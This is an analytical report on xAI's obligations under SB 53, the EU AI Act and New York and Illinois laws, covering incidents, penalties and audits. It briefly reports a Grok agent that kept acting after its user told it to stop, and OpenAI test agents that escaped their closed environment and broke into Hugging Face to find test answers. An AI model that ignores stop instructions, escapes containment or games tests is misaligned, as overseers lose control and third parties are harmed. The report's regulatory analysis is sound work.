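California's fourth category covers only deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The false answer went to a user, and it may not have been deception, because the requests didn't appear in Grok Bot's own logs and the agent may have had no record of them to check. The case doesn't meet the EU definition either without evidence that the requests infringed someone's rights or seriously harmed them. At most, this was a near miss. But a loss-of-control assessment should still examine an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop, even if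 that behaviour is called a product feature.

The last case exposed the most sensitive data. Grok Build gave each published app a web address containing four random words, but a flaw in how it built those addresses let outsiders find them in public databases of internet traffic. Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* reported that the security company Claroc found thousands of exposed users, including a hospital group, a fire department and xAI itself. Claroc estimated that about 2% of the apps held material of high or critical severity. *Elon Musk'ın Yapay Zekâsı Kendi Şirketini de Yaktı*, on the Turkish site Webtekno, reported that the exposed files included intensive-care patients' laboratory results and that Grok Build's default setting opened each app to anyone with the link.

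Claroc reported the flaw on 8 November. According to Webtekno, xAI took only hours to remove 24 apps made by its own staff but left other organisations' apps online for days. Engadget adds that xAI didn't respond until Claroc tagged Musk and another company official on X.

Exposing patient records could have infringed EU data protection duties, and the AI Office had full enforcement powers by November. A report would have been due by 13 November if this was a serious cybersecurity breach, or by 23 November if it infringed fundamental-rights obligations. xAI's best argument against a duty to report is that Grok wrote the apps but didn't cause the exposure, which came from the address format and the default sharing setting.

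| Incident | EU duty in force? | EU serious incident? | SB 53 in force? | Critical safety incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt change, May 2025 | No | Unlikely | No | No |
| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | No | Arguable | No | No |
| Sexualised images, 2025–26 | Probably | Probably | From 1 January 2026 | No |
| Code uploads, July 2026 | Depends on the model | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Unprompted access requests, autumn 2026 | Probably | Unlikely | Yes | No |
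| Exposed apps, November 2026 | Probably | Arguable | Yes | No |

### xAI's promise to report

In its June 2026 framework, xAI promises to send authorities any report the law requires. This adds nothing to the law, and its value depends on how xAI decides which incidents it must report. The framework doesn't define "serious" or "critical", give deadlines, or say who decides. A staff member who came across the images or the exposed apps could not use it to work out whether to alert the AI Office.

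xAI does commit to investigating the causes and effects of critical incidents. But it says only that it "may" carry out a post-mortem afterwards, and that it "may" use the findings to change its practices. An optional post-mortem is compatible with SB 53, which doesn't require one. Under the Code, every final report needs a root-cause analysis, so for serious incidents xAI has to do much of this work anyway. The framework would be clearer if it said so.

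The framework is better on detecting incidents. The channels xAI lists are similar to those in the Code, which requires signatories to review social media and make it easy for third parties to report. Under the Code, signatories should also tell third parties which direct channels are available, but the framework refers only to "appropriate reporting channels" without identifying them. Claroc's difficulty in getting a response suggests that those channels don't always work.

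xAI makes no commitment in the framework to tell the public or the people affected about an incident. Neither set of rules requires it to.

### What the public will learn

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them with a records request. Legislators justified this by saying that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass the reports to the Legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government. In Europe, the Act's confidentiality rules cover whatever the AI Office receives under Article 55, and the Code doesn't require companies to publish their incident reports.

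From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The public won't learn which models were involved, as CalMatters noted. If the office had reviewed no incidents, readers would know that it hadn't reviewed any report from xAI. Any other total wouldn't settle whether it had, partly because members of the public can submit reports too.

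Members of the public report incidents through the same portal as developers, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes as confidential. Cal OES must review reports from developers but may ignore those from the public. The EU's general complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Insiders can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider.

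xAI doesn't appear to have disclosed any filing under either law.

### OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI handled an incident more openly in the same period. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR published an independent investigation that found about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

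OpenAI also filed a serious incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the report may not have been required. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. The rules leave room for both views because the Code sets a five-day reporting deadline for cyberattacks, but the Act's list of outcomes that make an incident serious doesn't mention them. An attack that causes no serious harm to property, health, infrastructure or rights could therefore have a deadline under the Code without being a serious incident under the Act.

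The comparison isn't entirely fair to xAI, since no Grok model is known to have attacked another company. OpenAI also wasn't the first to reveal the attack. A year ago, Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no public reporting procedure at xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published reports on how people misused their models, while xAI hadn't said whether it would.

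In 2026, OpenAI published a detailed account of the attack, and outsiders know that it filed a report. xAI has not published a comparable account of the sexualised images or indicated whether it filed a report on them. It could clarify whether it filed without revealing anything confidential, by publishing the date of its report to the AI Office or explaining why it believed it didn't have to file one.

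## What can regulators make xAI do now, and what have they done?

The European Commission can demand xAI's unpublished documents, test its models and, in an extreme case, take Grok off the EU market. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but would probably need another state law to make xAI correct a document. By early December 2026, neither was publicly known to have acted against xAI over its safety documentation. The known actions against the company were taken under other laws, mostly over the sexualised images Grok produced in late 2025 and early 2026.

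### The Commission's powers

Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, and the AI Office does this work for it. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers:

- **Requests for information.** Under Article 91, it can require documents and any further information it needs to check compliance.
- **Evaluations.** Under Article 92, it can test a model when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for technical access, including source code, and appoint independent experts.
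- **Measures.** Under Article 93, it can request changes from the provider. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.
- **Fines.** Under Article 101, it can fine a provider for intentional or negligent breaches. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported.

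The Commission can also fine a company that ignores a request, gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a measure. xAI could therefore face a fine for obstructing an inquiry even if its models and documents comply with the rules.

The evaluation power depends on the Commission's ability to run difficult tests. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on companies' claims, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German trade report citing Heise. Grok 4.6 at its highest effort setting would be an obvious model to test.

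The Commission may open a structured dialogue with the company before requesting a measure. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond before imposing a fine. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

### How xAI's signature affects supervision

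The AI Office will hold xAI to the Code's Safety and Security chapter on systemic risk, the only chapter xAI signed. xAI can be fined for breaching the Act, but not just for breaking a commitment in the Code. Still, the Code makes a breach of the Act easier to show. For example, the Act requires companies to report incidents "without undue delay", and a company that promised to report within 15 days would struggle to defend taking three months.

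Signing can also reduce a fine, since Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount. This helps xAI with fines over how it handles its models' risks, but not with fines over its training-content summary or copyright policy, where outsiders can more easily see its shortfalls.

The AI Office has become less patient since August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's supervision was very cooperative until then. The Office now expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with all three of its chapters in some other way.

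### California's powers

SB 53's penalty section covers four failures by a large frontier developer:

- not publishing or sending a compliant document;
- making a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits;
- not reporting a critical safety incident;
- not following its own framework.

The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports but can't fine anyone.

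The section provides for a civil penalty but doesn't mention court orders. To seek a court order, the attorney general would probably use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Breaking another statute can count as an unlawful practice, so the attorney general could argue that selling a model without a compliant transparency report is unfair competition, and ask a court to make xAI publish one. No court is known to have ruled on this use of SB 53, and xAI could reply that the legislature meant the civil penalty to be the only remedy.

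The attorney general, Rob Bonta, can also issue investigative subpoenas, and he announced on 1 October 2026 that he had served one on OpenAI. Hirst and Hossain, writing for the law firm Jenner & Block, report that he had earlier announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws.

### Counting violations

SB 53 doesn't define a violation, so the most xAI could owe depends on how a court counts violations. The totals below assume that the court agrees xAI has failed on each point and imposes the maximum penalty for every violation.

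- **By document.** The June framework, the missing justification for revising it, the three incomplete model cards and the Grok 4.6 card's misleading statement about thresholds make six violations, or $6 million.
- **By missing item.** The framework lacks three required subjects and the three cards clearly fail on eight points between them. With the justification and the statement, that makes 13 violations, or $13 million.
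- **By day.** The justification was due by 30 July. By 2 December it was 125 days late, which would come to $125 million for that failure alone.

If xAI published no cards for Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7, and both models are covered, each missing card would add one violation to the first two totals.

Counting violations per document fits the text best, because the statute penalises a failure to publish a "compliant document". A daily count is the least likely, because legislatures that want daily penalties usually write them into the law, and California's did not. Since the amount depends on severity, a missing contact address would presumably cost far less than $1 million.

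Penalties per violation are much smaller under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53, but courts can count violations much more broadly. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would equal the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. xAI could reach that number quickly if a court counted every customer who relied on a misleading passage in a model card.

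### How large are these fines for xAI?

Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that xAI had revenue of $107 million in the quarter to September 2025, or $428 million at an annual rate. That is too small to include X, which xAI already owned. Reuters reported that SpaceX had revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion in 2025.

| Penalty | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| EU fine based on xAI's own revenue | 3% × $428 million ≈ $12.8 million, which is below the €15 million alternative | €15 million |
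| EU fine based on SpaceX's revenue | 3% × $15–16 billion | $450–480 million |
| SB 53, counted by document | 6 × $1 million | $6 million |
| SB 53, counted by missing item | 13 × $1 million | $13 million |

The two laws' maximum penalties are similar for xAI alone but very different for SpaceX. The EU maximum is 3% of annual revenue, which SpaceX earns in about 11 days. SpaceX earns California's $13 million in about seven hours.

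These are 2025 figures, and the Commission would use figures from the financial year before its decision. A fine in 2027 would be based on 2026 figures, when SpaceX owned xAI for about eleven months and both businesses probably grew.

SpaceX's turnover may not count. Article 101 refers to the turnover of the provider, and xAI's documents name a subsidiary as the provider. Unlike the Act's penalty rules for other companies, Article 101 doesn't use the word "undertaking", which in EU competition law can cover a whole corporate group. xAI could argue that the difference was deliberate.

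The Commission probably has the better argument. EU courts presume that a parent controls a wholly owned subsidiary, and they have used group turnover to set the maximum fine under both competition and data protection law. The Act also requires fines to be dissuasive, and €15 million would hardly dissuade a company of SpaceX's size. SpaceX has since folded xAI's operations into its own AI unit, which makes the two harder to separate. The Commission does impose fines of this order. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, etailment reported.

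In California, the parent's revenue affects only whether xAI counts as a large frontier developer. The maximum penalty per violation is the same whether a company has $600 million in revenue or $16 billion.

### Which gaps could an enforcer order xAI to close?

| Gap | European Commission | California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Training summary names no dataset and no crawled website except X | Can order xAI to comply | No role under SB 53 |
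| No thresholds in the published framework | Can demand the full framework, but probably can't order xAI to publish it | Penalty; order only through the Unfair Competition Law |
| No justification for the June revision | Can demand the changelog | Penalty; order only through the Unfair Competition Law |
| Languages and contact details missing from the model cards | No matching public duty | Penalty; order only through the Unfair Competition Law |
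| Grok 4.5's late card | No matching deadline | Penalty only |
| No published manipulation test for Grok 4.5 or 4.6 | Can demand results or test the model itself | No matching duty |
| Possible failure to report the sexualised images | Can demand xAI's records | Not reportable |

The most direct order the Commission could give xAI concerns its training summary. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with Article 53, so it could tell xAI to name its main datasets and the websites it crawled most.

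The same clause does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. For those duties, the Commission can require mitigation only after its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. If xAI never tested Grok 4.6 for manipulation, the Commission could fine it for the omission and run the test itself, but it has no equally simple power to order xAI to run the test. xAI would probably offer to do so during a structured dialogue, since the Commission could otherwise fine it or restrict the model.

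xAI published its Grok 4.5 card six days after the launch. A court could now at most penalise the delay and order xAI to publish on time in future. The incident report is a harder case. If xAI should have reported the images in January 2026 and didn't, the original failure came before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The Commission could argue that the omission continued after that date because the report was still missing, but xAI would contest that.

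California could most easily get xAI to add a list of languages, a contact address and a paragraph on why the framework changed. These would take a day to write, and a letter from the attorney general might be enough to prompt xAI to add them.

### The information requests of August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it asked AI developers to detail their safety practices. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported the requests on 26 August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which can't be right if Euractiv had already reported them.

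Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered model safety and security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed training summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The Commission hasn't published a list of recipients of its information requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of Euronews reporting.

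xAI probably wasn't in the copyright group, because it had published summaries for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 by 12 August. It could have been included if the AI Office considered those summaries too thin to count as detailed, and if xAI had also stayed out of the informal talks.

xAI is more likely to have received the safety questions. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55. xAI had signed the Code's chapter on that article and had released a new flagship model twelve days earlier. But the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems, and no Grok model is known to have done that. If the AI Office sent requests only in response to such incidents, it may have left xAI out.

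A request is a preliminary step and doesn't mean that the Commission suspects a breach. The AI Office titled these "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies can decline to answer a simple request about an AI *system* but risk a fine for a misleading answer. Mondaq describes requests about general-purpose *models* as binding. If xAI received a request, the AI Office may already have its answers on the outside evaluators and thresholds missing from its public documents.

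### Cases in California

California's attorney general isn't known to have sued any developer under SB 53's penalty section. A watchdog group made the first public allegation of a violation in February 2026, against OpenAI over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reported that the alleged violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars and become the first test of the law.

When Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, he relied on older laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The suit concerns the July attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's assurances about how safely it tested its models. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California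 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Bonta's choice of laws makes sense for that case, because SB 53 mostly regulates what developers publish and report, while he wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models and make it give up profits. This means the state may also use the Unfair Competition Law against misleading safety claims by xAI, with or without SB 53.

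xAI is already a defendant in a private case under the same law. On 12 November four non-profits sued it along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names two SpaceX companies, SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, as Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report, explained.

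The suit concerns the danger of the models, not the quality of anyone's documents, and an order halting development would be extraordinary. But it could show how far private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law. Such groups can't collect penalties, but they can seek court orders if the companies' conduct cost them money or property. The plaintiffs argue that they had to divert resources from other work, a kind of loss that California's Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna. If the court lets them proceed, another group might try to use the same law to enforce SB 53's publication duties, although xAI would reply that the legislature gave enforcement to the attorney general.

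The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs over dangers to consumers, according to *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, a Reuters report published by CNA. The report doesn't name the other labs, so it's unclear whether xAI is among them.

### Actions over the Grok images

Bonta opened an investigation into the sexualised images in mid-January 2026, and on 16 January he sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop their creation and distribution. He relied on California's laws against non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and on its Unfair Competition Law. He gave xAI five days to show what it was doing about the problem. A week later, 35 US attorneys general sent xAI a joint letter with similar demands.

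A cease-and-desist letter is a warning, and only a court could turn its demands into an order. The California Attorney General's October release, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), still described the Grok matter only as an investigation opened in January.

The European Commission used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January it opened formal proceedings on whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform. Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry into X in February.

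As part of its Digital Services Act case, the Commission is examining whether X sent it a risk assessment before introducing Grok features that significantly changed the platform's risks. That duty covers image generation on X, and xAI can't avoid it by arguing that the underlying model poses no systemic risk, though that argument might protect it under the AI Act.

These proceedings can take years. The Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and restricted data access for researchers. All three were transparency failures, though none concerned AI.

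The AI Office may now be able to examine Grok's model, the chatbot and X together. According to Mondaq, it supervises AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms. Grok on X fits both descriptions.

### Can California enforce SB 53 without checking the facts?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader predecessor to SB 53 in 2024 but agreed, in a message quoted in the California Assembly analysis, that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". Critics doubt that SB 53 achieves this. Developers assess their own models and write the summaries, and the state has no routine power to inspect the tests. Newer laws partly address these gaps through audits. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

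Whistleblowers could make up for some of this, since an xAI employee might know whether thresholds exist. But SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers and all contractors. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell attributes this narrow coverage to late amendments.

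SB 53's defenders see disclosure as the first half of a "trust but verify" approach, a phrase that *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, took from the governor's expert working group. Developers choose their own safeguards, but once they publish them, anyone can compare their conduct with their promises. Outsiders caught xAI this way over Grok Code Fast 1, and under SB 53 a developer's own documents could now prove a violation.

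*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, supports the approach but concedes that verification needs work. California will have to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report also treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make. This matters a great deal for xAI, whose June framework contains almost no detail that anyone could check.

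Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI rests partly on comparing the company's public assurances about monitoring and isolated testing with what happened, so published promises did help him. But he alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and that it answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office. If a state can't get the underlying records even with subpoenas and an incident the company has admitted, it will have more trouble getting records from a company that has had no such incident.

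The missing languages, the late card and the undefined thresholds are visible in documents xAI published, so the attorney general could prove them without a subpoena. It would be much harder to prove that xAI broke its own framework, because the June version sets no limit that a test result could exceed.

The penalties could make this worse. A developer that publishes a numerical limit risks up to $1 million every time it releases a model that exceeds it, while one that publishes no limit may risk $1 million once, for an incomplete framework, and only if the attorney general decides to sue. Unless California treats missing limits as a serious violation, staying vague will be cheaper for developers.

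## What would newer laws add?

New York and Illinois have each passed a version of SB 53 that will apply to xAI, and California has passed two laws on AI auditors. The biggest change comes from Illinois, where an independent auditor must check xAI's compliance with the state's law every year from 2028, using records that the public can't see.

### Three versions of one law

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) share most of their text with SB 53, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, the $500 million revenue test and the ten subjects a framework must cover. If California's law covers xAI, so do these two. They also use California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so neither would have required a report on the sexualised images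 or a test for manipulation.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | Same as California |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Transparency report | Eleven items | Same | Same, with the risk summaries in a machine-readable format |
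| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Equivalent federal rules can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act, but only if the federal rules require independent audits |

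The higher penalty for repeat violations makes vague documents somewhat more expensive. With six violations, the count by document for xAI's current shortfalls in California, the maximum in New York or Illinois would be

$1 million + 5 × $3 million = $16 million.

If each missing item counted as a separate violation, there would be 13 violations and the total penalty would be $37 million, which SpaceX earned in about 21 hours in 2025. The three states' duties are cumulative, so one incomplete model card could lead to three separate penalties.

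New York's legislature originally passed maximum penalties of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

xAI's exposure in New York also starts small, because the cards it has published so far are for models it released before the law takes effect. The framework is the exception, since xAI must have a compliant one on its website from 1 January.

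### New York: more detail and less time

The June 2026 framework, which omits three of the ten subjects, will do worse in New York than in California because New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. xAI's two sentences on internal governance and its promise to apply safeguards "as appropriate" might pass as descriptions of an approach, but they would be hard to defend as detailed ones. The four subjects that xAI partly covers for California are therefore also at risk in New York.

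New York can also decide how much detail a framework needs. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement it, and can consider requiring developers to report or publish more, including information after an incident. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power over the contents of a framework. If New York's office required frameworks to state each threshold, xAI would have to define its thresholds or challenge the rule.

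New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Pozza, Scott and White call this a marked departure in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The deadline is also shorter than every one in the EU's Code except the two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The 72 hours can begin before a company has finished investigating, once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

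Three days is little time to report a critical safety incident when xAI's framework doesn't specify who decides whether to report. If xAI responded as slowly as it did to Claroc's report of the exposed apps, it could use up much of that time.

New York also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's identity, every name under which it does business, its offices in the state and three contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for xAI, but the filing would answer two questions that its own documents leave open:

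- **Which company is responsible?** xAI's framework and its October terms of service name different companies. The developer must file again whenever its details materially change or the model changes hands.
- **Does xAI accept that the law covers it?** The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. If xAI is on it, xAI could hardly argue later that none of its models exceeds the compute limit, though the list won't show which ones do.

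The ownership rules will reveal less. A private company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, but a company with a publicly traded parent must list only holders of 50% or more. xAI's parent, SpaceX, went public in June, so the 50% threshold will apply to xAI.

### Illinois: an annual audit

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), after the Illinois House passed it unanimously. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy industry lobbying, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

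From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. This requirement probably rules out firms that do only general security reviews, such as the SOC 2 evaluations xAI already commissions.

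The auditor can see all materials it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. For xAI, that access could settle several disputes:

- **The missing thresholds.** If xAI has a fuller framework with measurable risk tiers, the auditor can read it. If it has none, the auditor would have to describe that as a material deviation, because the act requires developers to describe how they define thresholds.
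- **The Grok 4.6 card.** xAI claimed that the model scored below the thresholds in its framework, which contains none. The audit covers the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor could ask for the number behind a claim like that.
- **The outside evaluators.** xAI wrote only that third parties "corroborated" its cyber results. An auditor could see who they were and what they tested.
- **Internal use.** The auditor could check whether xAI assesses the risks of using Grok on its own systems, which the June framework doesn't explain.

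Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, xAI must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The report must cover the methods, the deviations and the company's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it. The act doesn't set a date for finishing the first audit, so the public might not see one until well into 2028 or later.

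The audit is seriously limited because auditors will check whether a company complies with the act and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. The act doesn't require them to repeat any test, so an auditor could confirm that xAI ran a biology test and reported the score correctly without checking whether a higher effort setting would have raised it. xAI could also pass with very loose thresholds, though it would have to state them, which would let outsiders argue that they were too loose. xAI chooses and pays the auditor, who need only say whether the company has "substantially complied".

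It's also unclear who could carry out these audits. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that the infrastructure to do so credibly doesn't exist anywhere. The group wants national rules instead of state ones, but its objection has some merit. Few organisations can both examine a frontier model and produce a formal audit, and many of those that can may already have worked for the companies they would audit. Developers have about a year to find auditors, and the first round of audits is likely to be weak.

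Illinois also adds two smaller duties. The first is to make the risk summaries in a transparency report machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The act doesn't define the term, and xAI might argue that its current model cards qualify because software can extract their text. A file listing each test, setting and score would serve that purpose much better, and would have made errors such as the mislabelled score in the revised Grok 4.5 card easy to spot. The act sets no separate start date for transparency reports, so this duty seems to apply from January 2027 and could cover Grok 4.8 if xAI releases it after that.

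The second is broader whistleblower protection. Illinois copies SB 53's narrow protection for safety staff, but also amends its general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who reports a violation of the AI law in good faith. An engineer who knew that xAI's thresholds didn't exist and reported it would be covered, though probably only if they worked in Illinois.

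### California's laws on auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires xAI to do anything. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The text of the law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to hire one or undergo an audit to operate in California.

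The incentive to hire one shrank between the early drafts and the final law. An early version would have let courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is only relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm. That might still help xAI if someone sued it over Grok, but it's a weak reason to open its records.

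The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor can't assess its own work or assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Its report must describe what it didn't assess and any important gaps in its access. xAI left out this kind of information when it described the outside cyber tests of Grok 4.6 in one sentence, but the new law probably wouldn't have applied to those tests because they measured the model's abilities, not xAI's internal controls. The auditor gives its report to the company, which doesn't have to publish it.

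The two laws could still improve the Illinois audits, since a firm that met California's criteria would be a more credible choice for xAI. But the timing is poor, because California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit requirement begins, and California's register opens a year later.

### Proposals to amend SB 53

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year, based on technological developments, international standards and comments from interested groups, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). Only the legislature can adopt the updates.

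In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal came on or shortly before 22 August, and the deadline for passing bills that year was 31 August. The two auditor laws that Newsom signed in September did not change SB 53's duties on developers, so any amendment will have to wait for the session that begins this month.

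There has been even less time to act on the Carnegie Endowment's November report, in which Ziosi and twelve co-authors write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in US regulation of advanced AI. Besides better evaluation and fuller incident reports, they want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make progress much faster. xAI's framework barely covers the company's own use of Grok, so a stronger rule on internal use would affect xAI more than most of the report's other suggestions.

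Some of the report's contributors can now influence the outcome. One writer has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The law regulates both companies.

### Federal pre-emption

A December 2025 White House executive order seeks to limit the effect of state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, IAPP reported. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so xAI would remain subject to SB 53 unless the Justice Department persuaded a court that the Constitution or a federal statute overrides it, or Congress passed a law that does.

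The order didn't stop New York and Illinois, which both enacted their laws after it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Even Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the auditor laws, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). The dispute is therefore largely about how strict a national standard should be.

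The clauses on equivalent federal rules would matter if the federal government adopted a standard without overriding state laws. New York's clause, like California's, covers only incident reports, so xAI would still owe both states a framework and transparency reports. New York also requires companies to send it copies of their federal incident reports.

Illinois would accept compliance with a federal rule in place of compliance with its whole act, but only if the federal rule is about as strict on incident reporting and requires independent audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting. If the federal rule relied on self-assessment, xAI would still be subject to the Illinois audit.

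xAI could also challenge the state laws itself. Its compelled-speech argument against AB 2013, California's training-data law, could apply to any law that requires a published framework. Akerman, a law firm, offers the best counterargument, comparing SB 315 with federal securities laws, which require disclosure and leave the public to judge. It contrasts this with a Colorado law, SB 24-205, that it says tried to tell developers what their models should say or do.

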